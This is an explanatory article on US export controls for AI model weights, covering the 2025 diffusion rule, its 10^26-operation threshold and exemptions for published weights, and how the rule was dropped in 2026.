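# US export controls on AI model weights: the 2025 AI diffusion rule and what followed

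## Model weights and how US export control works

Export controls on AI model weights require a company to get its government's permission before it sends the trained core of an AI model to another country. The United States adopted such a control in January 2025. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually known as the diffusion rule, set license requirements for the chips that train advanced AI models and for the models' weights. The bureau (BIS) is the US Commerce Department office that controls exports of dual-use items, which have both civilian and military uses. BIS never enforced the rule. Commerce disowned it after four months and removed it from the regulations in November 2026 through BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). By then the department had used a different power to require licenses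 for two models from one company.

### What weights are, and why a copy matters

An AI model takes in text or images as numbers and runs them through a long series of arithmetic operations to produce an output. The arrangement of the operations is the model's architecture, which the developer designs and writes as code. The weights are numbers inside those operations that determine how heavily each intermediate result counts in the next step. A new model's weights are not yet useful, so it produces nonsense. Training feeds the model large quantities of data while an optimization algorithm scores its outputs and repeatedly makes small adjustments to the weights until the outputs improve. The final weights contain whatever the model has learned.

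Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, measure the effort of training a model by the total number of operations computers perform during training. This total differs from a computer's speed, which is the number of operations it performs per second. One Nvidia A100, a common data-center chip, is rated at 312 trillion operations a second, or about 1.9 × 10^20 a week. Reaching 10^26 operations, the threshold in two US policies, would take about 530,000 of these chips one week, or 20,000 of them half a year. Real training runs would take longer because chips work well below their rated speed.

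A trained model's weights are stored as a file. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters (the weights and the other values that training sets), according to *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026). At one byte per parameter, that is 2.8 terabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. Moonshot presented Kimi K3 as an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download. Most leading American developers keep their best models closed-weight, meaning that they sell access to the models but keep the weights private. Customers send questions to the company's servers, where the model runs, and receive only the answers.

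A developer that runs a model on its own machines can log requests, block dangerous ones and close a customer's account. It has none of these controls when someone else runs a copy of the weights. Developers also train their models to refuse certain requests, such as for help with a chemical weapon. This training is stored in the weights, but anyone who holds them can train the model further until it stops refusing. BIS was more cautious in the diffusion rule, saying that access to the weights makes it easier to remove the safeguards. The developer also cannot recall the weights once someone else has them. Anyone with basic equipment can copy them and send them across the world, so BIS thought even one diversion could be very hard to contain. A holder still needs computers to run the model, and these are expensive for the largest models, though running a model takes far fewer chips than training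 one.

The practical reason to control a model's weights rather than its other parts is that the other parts are easier to obtain. Architectures and supporting code are often public, and BIS judged that reverse engineering those that are not may be much easier than training new weights, which for an advanced model takes thousands of advanced chips and several months or more.

### The export control system

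The legal basis is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA), which authorizes the President to regulate exports of technologies and other items and directs the President to do so mainly through the Commerce Department, according to *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026), a report by Congress's audit office, the Government Accountability Office (GAO). BIS administers the controls under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which include the Commerce Control List, a catalog of items whose export may need a license. Commerce also investigates civil and criminal violations. The State Department controls most exports of weapons proper under its own regulations and its own list.

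An exporter first determines whether the regulations cover the item. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, they cover everything located in the United States, everything of US origin wherever it is, and certain foreign-made goods that contain US components or are made with US technology. They do not cover "published" information or software, meaning that which has been made available to the public without restrictions on further distribution. Open-weight models are therefore ordinarily not subject to export control.

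Being "subject to the EAR" does not in itself create a license requirement, and the regulations include an explicit warning against confusing the two. The exporter next looks for the item on the Commerce Control List. According to a Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) guide, exporters can classify an item themselves if they understand it technically and know how the list works, or they can ask BIS to classify it. An item that is subject to the regulations but not on the list is labeled EAR99 and usually needs no license, unless the destination, buyer or intended use triggers another restriction. For a listed item, the entry gives the reasons for control, and the exporter checks those reasons against the destination country.

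If that check turns up a license requirement, the exporter applies to BIS for a license, which covers the transactions described in the application. BIS often announces in advance whether it will presume approval or denial. A presumption of approval means that applicants can expect a license unless there is a reason to refuse it, and a presumption of denial means the opposite. A license exception lets anyone who meets its written conditions export without applying. The diffusion rule combined a worldwide license requirement for the weights it covered with a single license exception.

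### Reading the code 4E091

Every entry on the list has an Export Control Classification Number, or ECCN. The diffusion rule created ECCN 4E091 for the weights of certain advanced closed-weight models. According to an archived BIS page, *Commerce Control List*, the list has ten categories, numbered 0 to 9, each with the same five product groups, lettered A to E. In 4E091, the 4 stands for computers, the E stands for technology, and 091 is the entry's serial number within that group. Advanced AI chips are under 3A090, where 3 stands for electronics and A for equipment and components, and computers that contain those chips are under 4A090.

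"Technology" here has a narrower meaning than in everyday speech, roughly the information needed to develop, produce or use an item. Software has its own group, D, and BIS could conceivably have put weights there. The choice of group affects who may handle the weights inside the United States, because of how the regulations define an export.

### Exports in which nothing is shipped

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.13 Export* defines exports to include any "shipment or transmission out of the United States", by whatever means, even if there is no sale or second party. A developer that copies controlled weights from its server in Virginia to its own server in Dublin has exported them. Sending the file on from Dublin to Singapore is a reexport, and giving it to another company in Ireland is an in-country transfer. The diffusion rule applied to exports, reexports and in-country transfers.

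Information can also be exported without any file being sent. The University of Nevada, Reno's guidance page *Deemed exports* gives the examples of a conversation and of someone reading technical specifications or blueprints. Under the same section of the regulations, releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States is a "deemed export" to the country where that person most recently took citizenship or permanent residency. If an engineer with Indian citizenship and no US permanent residence opens controlled technology in San Francisco, the employer has made an export to India.

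The deemed-export provision covers technology and source code but expressly excludes object code, the form of a program that a machine executes. It therefore covers weights that BIS lists as technology but would not cover any that counted as object code.

The diffusion rule placed no new restriction on using a closed model over the internet. A customer in Brazil who asks such a model a question gets an answer but never receives the weights. BIS left this access open deliberately, because it wanted people around the world to keep using the most advanced American models while the weights stayed in places it considered secure.

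### From chips to weights

Controls on model weights grew out of controls on chips. On October 7, 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released a rule that required a license to send advanced chips, and certain machines for making them, to China. BIS said it was concerned that China would use them to modernize its military, design weapons (including weapons of mass destruction) and run mass surveillance. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) revised the technical limits and extended the controls to more countries. In December 2024, BIS added high-bandwidth memory, which large-scale training depends on. These controls make it harder for a country to train its own model, but they don't restrict the transfer of a finished model as a file.

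Model weights entered federal policy through a reporting requirement. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, applied to companies that were training or planning to train models with more than 10^26 operations. According to Heim and Koessler, these companies had to notify the government, report how they protected the weights against theft and intrusion, and share the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. The order did not restrict exports, but the diffusion rule later used the same 10^26 threshold for a license requirement.

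The order also asked Commerce for advice about models whose weights are widely available. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), another office of the department, responded in July 2024. It recommended monitoring open weights but not restricting them for the time being. NTIA found too little evidence about marginal risk, the danger that open weights add to what already exists, to conclude that restrictions were appropriate yet, but it also declined to conclude that they never would be. It proposed that the government collect evidence, compare it with thresholds for particular risks, and step in if a risk crossed its threshold.

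NTIA acknowledged that waiting has a drawback, because a capability may be impossible to remove from circulation once it appears in an open-weight model. A restriction therefore works best before release. For this reason, the office wanted the government to track how long open models take to match a new ability of the leading closed ones, an interval it called the "policymaking runway". It also doubted that any purely numerical test would last. Meta's Llama 3 8B, with eight billion parameters, outperformed the company's older Llama 2 70B, with seventy billion, on a number of benchmarks. NTIA listed export law in its recommendations as one possible basis for future restrictions but did not examine the legal question in detail.

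Six months later BIS followed the advice on open weights and did not restrict them. The diffusion rule covered both chips and the weights of closed models. It extended the license requirement for advanced chips to the whole world, with easier terms for eighteen allies and partners and ceilings on the computing power that most other countries could import. It kept the existing strict treatment of China and the other countries under a US arms embargo. It also required a license to export the weights of closed models trained with 10^26 operations or more.

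BIS saw the controls on chips and on weights as complementary. A hostile government or group can get an advanced model by training one, which requires chips, or by obtaining someone else's weights, so closing only one route leaves the other open. The reasoning is sound, but it assumes that chip controls can keep rivals from training models near the frontier, and Kimi K3 makes that assumption look weaker than it did in January 2025. In a joint British and American assessment from July 2026, reported by Woodward and Rogoyski, Kimi K3 was better at writing software exploits than any earlier open-weight model but still well behind the leading closed ones. It is hard to say how much of that gap is due to chip controls.

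The control on weights stayed in the regulations for 22 months:

- January 15, 2025: BIS publishes the diffusion rule, which creates 4E091 and gives companies until May 15 to comply.
- May 13, 2025: Commerce announces that it will rescind the rule and that it has told its staff not to enforce it.
- May 12, 2026: GAO concludes that the non-enforcement policy is itself a rule that Commerce should have submitted to Congress; the diffusion rule is still legally in effect.
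- June 2026: Commerce orders the AI company Anthropic to obtain licenses before it provides its two most advanced models to any foreign person, and Anthropic disables both for everyone, as Woodward and Rogoyski recount.
- November 19, 2026: A new BIS rule formally rescinds the diffusion rule and removes 4E091 from the list, as the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) confirms.

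## Which models the rule covered: the threshold of 10^26 operations

In the amended control list, the heading of ECCN 4E091 covers "'parameters' for an artificial intelligence model trained utilizing 10^26 or more 'operations'". BIS listed no further items under that heading, so the control's scope depends on how the entry's technical notes define "parameters" and "operations".

In the notes, "parameters" means model weights. "Operations" means the mathematical operations in pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from a very large body of data, and in any later training, including fine-tuning, a shorter round on selected data. Collecting and curating the data does not count, so a company that uses software to pick out useful pages from billions on the web can exclude that computation. In the explanatory part of the rule, BIS writes "more than" 10^26 operations, where the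 list has "or more". The difference has no practical effect, since no training run will land exactly on the number.

BIS did not control open-weight models. It also allowed limited further training on them and exempted closed models that fell behind the best published one.

### Counting the operations

BIS illustrated the count with about the simplest network there is, a single layer that connects I inputs to O outputs. The layer has N = I × O weights. To process one piece of data, the computer multiplies each weight by an input and adds the result to a running total. That makes two operations per weight, or 2N. Training also needs a backward pass, which works out how much each weight contributed to the error, and this takes another 4N. One piece of data therefore costs 6N operations, and a dataset of D pieces costs:

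operations = 6 × N × D

Engineers estimate that training a language model takes roughly 6 × N × D operations, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (words or fragments of words) in the training data. A model with 500 billion parameters and 35 trillion training tokens comes to 6 × (5 × 10^11) × (3.5 × 10^13), or 1.05 × 10^26 operations, so entry 4E091 would cover it. With 33 trillion tokens, the same model would come to 9.9 × 10^25 operations and need no license under this entry.

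Llama 3.1 405B, the largest model in a family that Meta released with open weights in 2024, is well below the threshold. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that tracks the computing power used to train AI models, estimates that training the model took 3.8 × 10^25 operations. By the formula, that corresponds to about 15.6 trillion tokens. Meta would have needed about 41 trillion tokens to reach the threshold with a model of that size.

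DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model from December 2024, falls much further below the threshold. It has 671 billion parameters but uses only about 37 billion for each token, and only the parameters in use add to the operation count. With 14.8 trillion training tokens, the formula gives about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a thirtieth of the threshold.

The count covers the operations that the training procedure requires, regardless of hardware limitations. Idle chip time does not add to it. On a plain reading, neither do test runs whose weights the company discards.

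BIS also wrote a rule for synthetic data, meaning training data generated by another model. If more than ten percent of a model's training operations involve unpublished data from a single generating model, the developer must add the operations used to produce that data to the model's total. If the generating model's weights are also unpublished, the developer must add the operations used to train it as well.

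Suppose a company trains a small model with 3 × 10^25 operations, a fifth of them on text written by its own larger closed model. Training the larger model took 8 × 10^25 operations, and writing the text took 10^24. The small model's total under the rule is 1.11 × 10^26, so it needs a license even though its own training used less than a third of the threshold. If the larger model had been open-weight, the total would have been 3.1 × 10^25. When several closed models each pass the ten percent mark, the developer adds only the training of the largest and counts no operation twice.

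### How many models crossed the line

BIS published the rule before any known model had reached the threshold. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) found no model above 10^26 operations in Epoch AI's database as of December 30, 2024. About 20 models appeared to exceed 10^25, the threshold in the European Union's AI Act.

Models trained with fewer than 10^26 operations were already stored around the world and available from foreign suppliers, so BIS thought that controls on them would be ineffective. Government experts expected the next generation, trained with about 10^26 operations, to significantly lower the barriers to dangerous activities. BIS therefore set the threshold to cover models that companies had yet to release.

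According to Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), the first model above the threshold was Grok-3, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in February 2025, within weeks of the rule's publication. A list Epoch AI compiled around mid-2025 has 33 models at 10^25 operations or more, but only two with estimates above 10^26. The table shows some of those estimates, the calculation for DeepSeek-V3, and a later Epoch AI figure for Grok 4.

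| Model | Estimated training operations | Share of the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 3% |
| GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 21% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | 38% |
| GPT-4o | 3.8 × 10^25 | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 | 6.4 × 10^25 | 64% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1.5 × 10^26 (speculative) | 150% |
| Grok-3 | 4.6 × 10^26 | 460% |
| Grok 4 | about 5 × 10^26 | about 500% |

Most of the figures for closed models are rough because their developers rarely publish the number of parameters or tokens. When it can, Epoch AI calculates the operations from those two numbers, or from the type and number of chips and the length of the training run. Otherwise it infers the total from a model's scores on standard tests. When Epoch tested this method on models whose true totals it knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, and the one for DeepSeek-V2 was more than four times too high.

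An error of that size can put a model on the wrong side of the threshold. Epoch AI estimated that Anthropic had probably trained Claude Opus 4 with between 5 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^26 operations, so it is unclear whether 4E091 would have covered the model. Epoch AI gave no estimate for several other leading models, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The companies can count their own operations, so the uncertainty would have been a problem mainly for outsiders checking compliance.

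There is no count for late 2026, but in May 2025 Epoch AI projected about 10 notable models above 10^26 operations by 2026 and around 30 by the start of 2027. For 2027, its cautious scenario gave about 10 and its aggressive scenario about 80. Epoch AI counted all versions built on one large training run as a single model, whereas an exporter would have had to classify each set of weights it wanted to send abroad.

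The projection is hard to check because developers disclose little about their training runs. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, the computation used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. If the largest run had grown at that rate since Grok-3, it would now use about 8 × 10^27 operations, or 80 times the threshold. But a September 2026 copy of Epoch AI's summary of its findings still lists Grok 4 as the largest known run. Either the largest runs have grown more slowly than the trend, or companies no longer disclose enough for outsiders to estimate them. The second explanation is probably at least partly right, since there were many models Epoch could not estimate even in 2025.

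In two years, the fixed threshold went from covering no known model to covering perhaps a few dozen. Epoch projected that it would cover more than 200 by 2030 and concluded that regulators would have to handle the growing number of models or raise the threshold.

### Why BIS counted operations

BIS was concerned about what models can do, and it used the number of training operations as a "reasonable proxy" for that. It relied on research showing that a model's performance depends largely on its number of parameters, the size of its dataset and the amount of computation used to train it. It also pointed out that developers set a budget of operations before training starts. A company therefore knows early on whether its model will need a license, well before anyone can test what the model does.

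Heim and Koessler defend the measure more fully, arguing that operations are easy to calculate and that a developer can estimate the number before training and work it out exactly before release. The number also tracks cost, since developers pay for computation roughly in proportion to how much they use. A high threshold therefore spares universities and small companies without a separate exemption. They also think cheating is hard, because a model trained with less computation will generally be weaker and less dangerous.

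They add that outsiders such as cloud companies could verify the total without seeing trade secrets. But *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a study of technical ways to monitor AI training, found that none of the compute-based regimes it examined had an independent technical way to check the totals that developers report. Likewise, under 4E091 the exporter would have counted the operations itself.

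BIS itself said that the link between operations and ability holds only for a given model architecture. Companies differ in their architectures and training methods, and they keep improving both. Grok 4 does not fit this link well. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, xAI pre-trained it on more data than any earlier model had received, yet evaluators did not find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4. Some observers suspect that xAI lacked other companies' improvements in method. Those improvements come partly from large numbers of experiments, whose computation is not counted in the finished model's total.

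One model does not refute the correlation between training operations and capability, which holds over many orders of magnitude. The operation count is a good guide to which of two models is more capable when one was trained with 10^24 operations and the other with 10^26, but a poor one when both are within a factor of about three of the threshold, where an exporter would most want a clear answer. It can also mislead for specialized models, since some small biological models may be dangerous at a tiny fraction of the threshold.

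### More ability from fewer operations

Pistillo and Villalobos describe four ways to make a model more capable without crossing a threshold of this kind. They wrote about Executive Order 14110 and the EU's AI Act, neither of which had notes as detailed as those to 4E091. BIS addressed three of the four methods by counting more of the work toward the total. This stops a company from leaving operations out, but does much less about techniques that get more capability from each operation.

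Fine-tuning is the simplest case. The executive order left it unclear whether fine-tuning counted, so a developer could stop pre-training just below the threshold and call the rest of the training fine-tuning. Pistillo and Villalobos found a measurable performance gain of about 2% once fine-tuning reached 14.4% of the original training computation, and they recommended counting fine-tuning when it exceeded 15%. BIS went further and counted all of it, which closes the gap, at least in how computation is counted.

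Heim and Koessler had advised against counting fine-tuning toward the total. They argued that the research linking computation to performance is about pre-training, and that fine-tuning usually adds only about 1%. They also argued that developers fine-tune the same model many times, often after it has passed to another company, so someone would have to recalculate the total each time. This last objection is weaker for an export control on closed weights, because few companies hold them.

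But Heim and Koessler also report that changes made after pre-training can improve a model as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training computation. If a company got a gain of that size from fine-tuning that added 1% to the computation, a model pre-trained with 5 × 10^25 operations would total 5.05 × 10^25 with fine-tuning included. That is about half the threshold, but the model would perform like one well above it.

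BIS had more to gain from counting synthetic data. Pistillo and Villalobos describe a gap they call model reuse, which covers several techniques for training a new model with the help of an existing one. The best known is distillation, in which the new model learns from the old one's outputs. Reuse can cut the training computation needed by a factor of up to about ten, so a developer could match a model trained with 10^26 operations using only about 10^25. Pistillo and Villalobos wanted regulators to account for that saving when they apply a threshold. BIS instead added the older model's training to the new model's total, which puts the new model in this example over the threshold.

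The synthetic-data note still has gaps. A company can keep each closed generating model below ten percent of the training operations, or it can use an open-weight model, whose own training does not count. The note also does not cover data that someone has already published. If the data comes from a competitor's closed model, the exporter has no way to look up how many operations went into training that model. It is also unclear whether the note covers an older model that grades the new model's answers but writes none of the training text.

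In model expansion, a developer trains a small model, enlarges it and continues training. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that this takes 20 to 76 percent fewer operations than training the large model from scratch. The executive order did not make clear whether to add the operations from the two stages together. The notes to 4E091 count every step of pre-training and subsequent training, which most naturally includes training the small model. But BIS did not adjust for the saving. With a 76 percent saving, a developer could use 2.4 × 10^25 operations across both stages to match a model trained from scratch with 10^26, and would need no license.

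BIS left the fourth gap open. A developer can have a model do more work each time someone uses it, such as by reasoning at length or trying many answers and keeping the best. The notes count this work only when its output becomes training data. According to Pistillo and Villalobos, using 100 to 1,000 times more computation at use than would normally be efficient can make up for about 100 times less in training, and in mathematics and coding, still more computation at use can make up for 1,000 to 10,000 times less. *Beyond Training* (2026), a study of how governments might regulate computation at use, also puts the reduction in training at roughly a factor of 100, so an ability that would otherwise take 10^26 training operations may need only 10^24.

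This is the largest of the savings and the hardest to account for in a control on weights. The extra computation happens when the model is run, after the weights have been exported, and the exporter may not know how a foreign buyer will run it. Chip controls give some protection, since anyone who obtains the weaker model needs many chips to get the greater ability from it. Needing those chips is less of an obstacle for a government than for a small group, and it matters less still if the holder needs only a few answers.

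### The threshold as a first filter

Heim and Koessler accept that the number of operations is a crude proxy for a model's ability and an even cruder one for its risk. They argue that a threshold should serve only as an initial filter, quickly and easily identifying the models that deserve a closer look. Tests of what those models can do then determine which precautions are necessary. If a threshold used this way catches a harmless model, its developer has to complete some paperwork and an evaluation. *Beyond Training* similarly calls compute thresholds a useful pre-screen at the training stage.

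The executive order mostly fits that description, because it required companies above 10^26 operations to report to the government. The diffusion rule fits it less well. A company whose model exceeded the threshold needed an export license, and BIS would presume denial for destinations outside a list of allies and partners. BIS said the presumption would ensure that every application got the same close scrutiny, and an official could in principle have approved the export of a model that had proved harmless. But the applicant would have had to overcome the presumption, so the operation count largely settled a question that Heim and Koessler would leave to capability tests. They do allow precautions based on computation alone, provided regulators can lift them later if they prove unnecessary.

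The defense also doesn't apply to models that the filter misses. A model that became dangerously capable with 5 × 10^25 operations would not have come up for review under 4E091. Heim and Koessler expect this problem to grow, since better algorithms gradually reduce the computation needed for a given ability. That is a reason to lower the threshold over time, but the number of models above it is also growing, which is a reason to raise it.

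Measuring ability directly would avoid the dilemma, but a model can't be tested until it has been trained, and Heim and Koessler consider such tests much harder to do reliably than counting operations. BIS said that it would consider better measures as they became available. California's 2025 AI safety law, SB 53, uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations and, like 4E091, includes fine-tuning in the count. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), most of the law's requirements apply only if the developer also had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. The revenue test keeps small firms exempt from these requirements as computation gets cheaper. It would suit an export control less well, because a small company's weights are just as useful to whoever steals them.

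## The exemption for published weights and the threshold that rose with them

Two notes in entry 4E091 could still exempt a model trained with more than 10^26 operations. BIS expected open models to keep improving and wanted to control only weights better than any a foreign government could already download.

### Weights that anyone can download

Note 1 confirms that the general exemption for published information, in section 734.7 of the regulations, applies to model weights, with no upper limit on training compute. A company could train a model with 10^27 operations and, without a license, post the weights on a public website where people in any country could download them. It would need a license to send the same file privately to a customer in Brazil.

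An open-weight model may not be "published" in the legal sense. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the strongest open-weight model in late 2026, comes with Moonshot AI's own license, according to its download page, *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*. Many developers write their own licenses, often to limit commercial use. Such limits probably make no difference under section 734.7, which is about passing the weights on. But the weights are probably not published if the license forbids recipients to share them or if the developer decides who may download them.

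### The floating threshold for closed models

Note 2 is more complicated, and summaries of it often simplify the test. It starts from the most advanced published model, judged by its results on an aggregate of widely used benchmarks (standard tests of AI models). The next step is to work out how many operations a developer would need to train an equally capable model with the most efficient methods anyone has published. Call that number R. Entry 4E091 does not cover a closed model trained with fewer than R operations. Since the entry starts at 10^26 anyway, the effective threshold is:

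threshold for closed models = the higher of 10^26 and R

Suppose the best published model took 3 × 10^26 operations to train and its developer used the most efficient published methods, so that R is also 3 × 10^26. A closed model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations is then no longer controlled, while one trained with 4 × 10^26 still needs a license. Both would have needed a license before the open model was published.

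R can also differ from the number of operations that went into the published model. It is lower if the developer wasted computation, and higher if the developer used efficient methods it kept secret, since others would need more operations to get the same result. The table shows how this changes the outcome for the two closed models.

| Operations used for the best published model | R | Closed model at 2 × 10^26 | Closed model at 4 × 10^26 |
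|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10^26 | 3 × 10^26 | exempt | license needed |
| 3 × 10^26 | 1.5 × 10^26 | license needed | license needed |
| 3 × 10^26 | 5 × 10^26 | exempt | exempt |

BIS added that R should not decrease when algorithms improve. Otherwise a company could export a model legally in March and find in April that it needed a license for the next copy, because a new research paper had lowered the number. This makes the threshold more predictable but a somewhat less accurate measure of a model's ability. If R is 3 × 10^26 and a company privately discovers how to get the same ability from half as many operations, it could train a closed model with 2.5 × 10^26 operations that performs like one trained with 5 × 10^26 by the older methods. That model would need no license, even though it would be well ahead of anything published.

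In the explanatory part of the rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security described a different test, under which it would not require a license for closed models "less powerful than the most powerful open-weight model". Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, a trade law firm, summarized the rule the same way, adding that such models would be exempt even above 10^26 operations. Under this test, the efficient model in the last example would need a license because it is more capable than the best published model. An inefficient closed model, trained with 4 × 10^26 operations but weaker than the best published model, would be exempt, whereas Note 2 would still control it.

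The notes are part of the regulation itself, so an exporter would have had to follow them. The explanation could at most have helped to interpret them. BIS never enforced the rule, so it never had to reconcile the two versions, but the difference would have mattered a great deal by 2026.

### Further training on an open model

Companies often train open-weight models further on their own data. BIS did not want to control these modified models, so Note 1 also exempts them if the additional training stays within an allowance, even if the company does not publish the result.

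BIS gave two different figures for the allowance. In its explanation the fixed amount is 2 × 10^25 operations, but in the entry it is 2.5 × 10^25, and the entry is the binding text. The larger figure also fits better with the rest of the provision. It is exactly a quarter of 10^26, and the alternative limit is a quarter of R:

allowance = the higher of 2.5 × 10^25 and 0.25 × R

ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow*, a law firm's guide to the rule, gives the correct fixed amount but describes the 25 percent as a share of the operations used to train the most advanced open-weight model. The entry defines it as a share of R, the number of operations the best published methods would require.

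With R at 3 × 10^26 operations, the allowance is 7.5 × 10^25. A company could take the best published model, train it with another 6 × 10^25 operations, keep the new weights private and send them abroad without a license. If it used 8 × 10^25, it would need a license, because the extra training would exceed the allowance and the model's total of 3.8 × 10^26 would exceed R.

The allowance hardly matters for older open models. Training Llama 3.1 405B took about 3.8 × 10^25 operations, and another 8 × 10^25 would bring the total to about 1.18 × 10^26. That is above the original threshold but well below R, so Note 2 would exempt the resulting model even though the additional training would exceed the allowance.

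BIS described the permitted training as "relatively small". It is small compared with a frontier training run, but the minimum allowance of 2.5 × 10^25 operations is more than the estimated total for training GPT-4. Kimi K3, the model from which Moonshot built K3.1 Pro, uses about 104 billion parameters for each token. At six operations per parameter per token, the minimum allowance would be enough to train Kimi K3 on another 40 trillion tokens, more than twice as many as Meta used to train Llama 3.1 405B.

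K3.1 Pro shows how much a model can gain from further training alone. According to Huxiu's *Kimi最大迷思是，它什么都想要，但卡是有限的* (2026), Moonshot kept K3's size and did not repeat the pre-training, but used much more computation for later training. This was mainly reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from a score. K3.1 Pro scored about 55 on an index run by Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, compared with about 44 for K3. Another company could have tried something similar in private with the published K3. There seems to be no public estimate of how many operations Moonshot's additional training took, so it is unclear whether such an improvement would have fit within the allowance. If it would, a company could have built a closed model well ahead of every published one and exported it freely.

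### Who would have worked out the number

An exporter could apply Note 2 by classifying its own model or by asking BIS to classify it. An exporter that classified its own model would rely on guidance published by BIS or on technical opinions from the Energy Department and the US AI Safety Institute, at that time the Commerce Department's office for testing AI models. In its explanation, BIS said the two agencies would determine which open-weight model was the most powerful. That is a larger role than they have in the entry, which allows for the possibility that they had not published any opinions.

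Without official guidance, self-classification would have been difficult. The exporter would have had to choose the benchmarks, identify the best published model, survey the published training methods and estimate how many operations the best one would take. ArentFox Schiff suggested that anyone who found this too difficult could send BIS a classification request. Most exporters would probably have done so, since an honest mistake about R could have led to an unlicensed export.

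A foreign developer has no duty to tell the US government how many operations it used in training. Moonshot's technical report on K3 does not disclose the number of training tokens, the number or type of chips used for the main training run, or the total chip time, as Wallstreetcn's *一文读懂Kimi K3 预训练* notes. Note 2 partly avoids this problem, because R does not depend on what the developer did. US officials could download the weights, run the benchmarks themselves and estimate how many operations it would take to match the results.

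The last of these steps is the weak one. If an official estimate were off by a factor of 2.2, as Epoch AI's estimates from test scores can be, a central value of 3 × 10^26 would be compatible with anything from about 1.4 × 10^26 to 6.6 × 10^26, a range that includes both closed models in the earlier example. BIS could have given exporters certainty by publishing a single number, but that number would have been partly a policy choice.

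### Why BIS left open weights alone

BIS said the exemption was consistent with its general practice, and requiring a license to publish weights would also have raised constitutional questions about free speech. BIS further justified the exemption by judging that the best open models were weaker than the best closed ones. It attributed the gap to open models being trained with less computation and to closed developers keeping efficient methods to themselves.

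BIS also concluded that the benefits of open weights outweighed their risks "for now". Small research groups can use open weights to study the safety of AI models and develop defenses against cyberattacks. Small companies can build products that require expertise the large developers lack. BIS gave the example of translation software, where small firms had used open-weight models to make many of the leading applications. Governments and independent researchers can examine the models for dangers. BIS wrote that only the developer of a closed model, those who negotiate access with the developer, and thieves can make full use of its weights.

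BIS exempted closed models weaker than the best open model for a separate reason. Anyone who wants an advanced model for a hostile purpose can download the best open one, so they have no incentive to steal a weaker one. Requiring a license for the weaker model would therefore cost its developer money without improving security.

### The objection that publication was a way out

The exemption is hard to reconcile with BIS's own account of the danger. BIS warned that a terrorist group that obtained a model's weights could keep the model's abilities permanently, and any such group can download published weights on the day they are released. It seems backward to control a file in a guarded data center but not the same file on a public website.

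BIS could reasonably defend the exemption in January 2025 because the models it feared did not yet exist in open form. That defense depended on the state of the technology at the time, but Note 1 would have applied just as fully to a later published model that could help design a biological weapon. BIS promised to monitor the risks of open models and consider further action, but it could not have recalled weights that were already public.

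Some developers take precautions of their own. *Kimi K3.1 Pro 출시* (2026), a summary on a Korean forum for software developers, reports that Moonshot removed cybersecurity-related data from part of K3.1 Pro's training before publishing the model. No regulation required Moonshot to do this. The model's score on the company's own test of writing exploits (programs that take advantage of security flaws) fell modestly, from 90.5% to 81.0%.

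A related worry is that the exemption gave companies a reason to publish their weights. A company that could not get a license to export its closed model could legally publish the weights instead. Few companies would have wanted to, because competitors could then offer the same model, which would usually cost the company more than losing a few export destinations.

Companies that publish their weights have commercial reasons stronger than any saving on export licenses. Moonshot had to stop accepting new subscribers three days after it unveiled Kimi K3 in July 2026, because demand exceeded its computing capacity. Krywko (2026) explains in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* that publishing the weights lets other organizations run the model on their own machines, so it can spread much further than Moonshot's chips would allow. Publishing makes sense for a company with a good model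 and too few chips under almost any export rule. The exemption may have changed the occasional close decision, but it probably had little effect on who publishes.

### Whether open models make the control pointless

BIS wanted AI to spread in stages, so that governments and developers could learn about the risks of each generation and prepare safeguards before its weights were everywhere. It never aimed to keep a given level of ability away from other countries forever. BIS had anticipated the objection that guarding closed models seems futile if open ones catch up, and it conceded most of this objection by adopting a floating threshold. On this view, the control delays the spread of AI, and its usefulness depends on how long open models take to match closed ones.

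In late 2026, open-weight models were between three and seven months behind closed ones, depending on the measure. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, used an Artificial Analysis index that puts old and new models on a common scale to find when a publicly available closed model had first matched each open-weight model's score. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days before Moonshot published Kimi's weights on November 4. No better open model had appeared by December 3, so by then the gap had grown to 93 days. The leading closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind.

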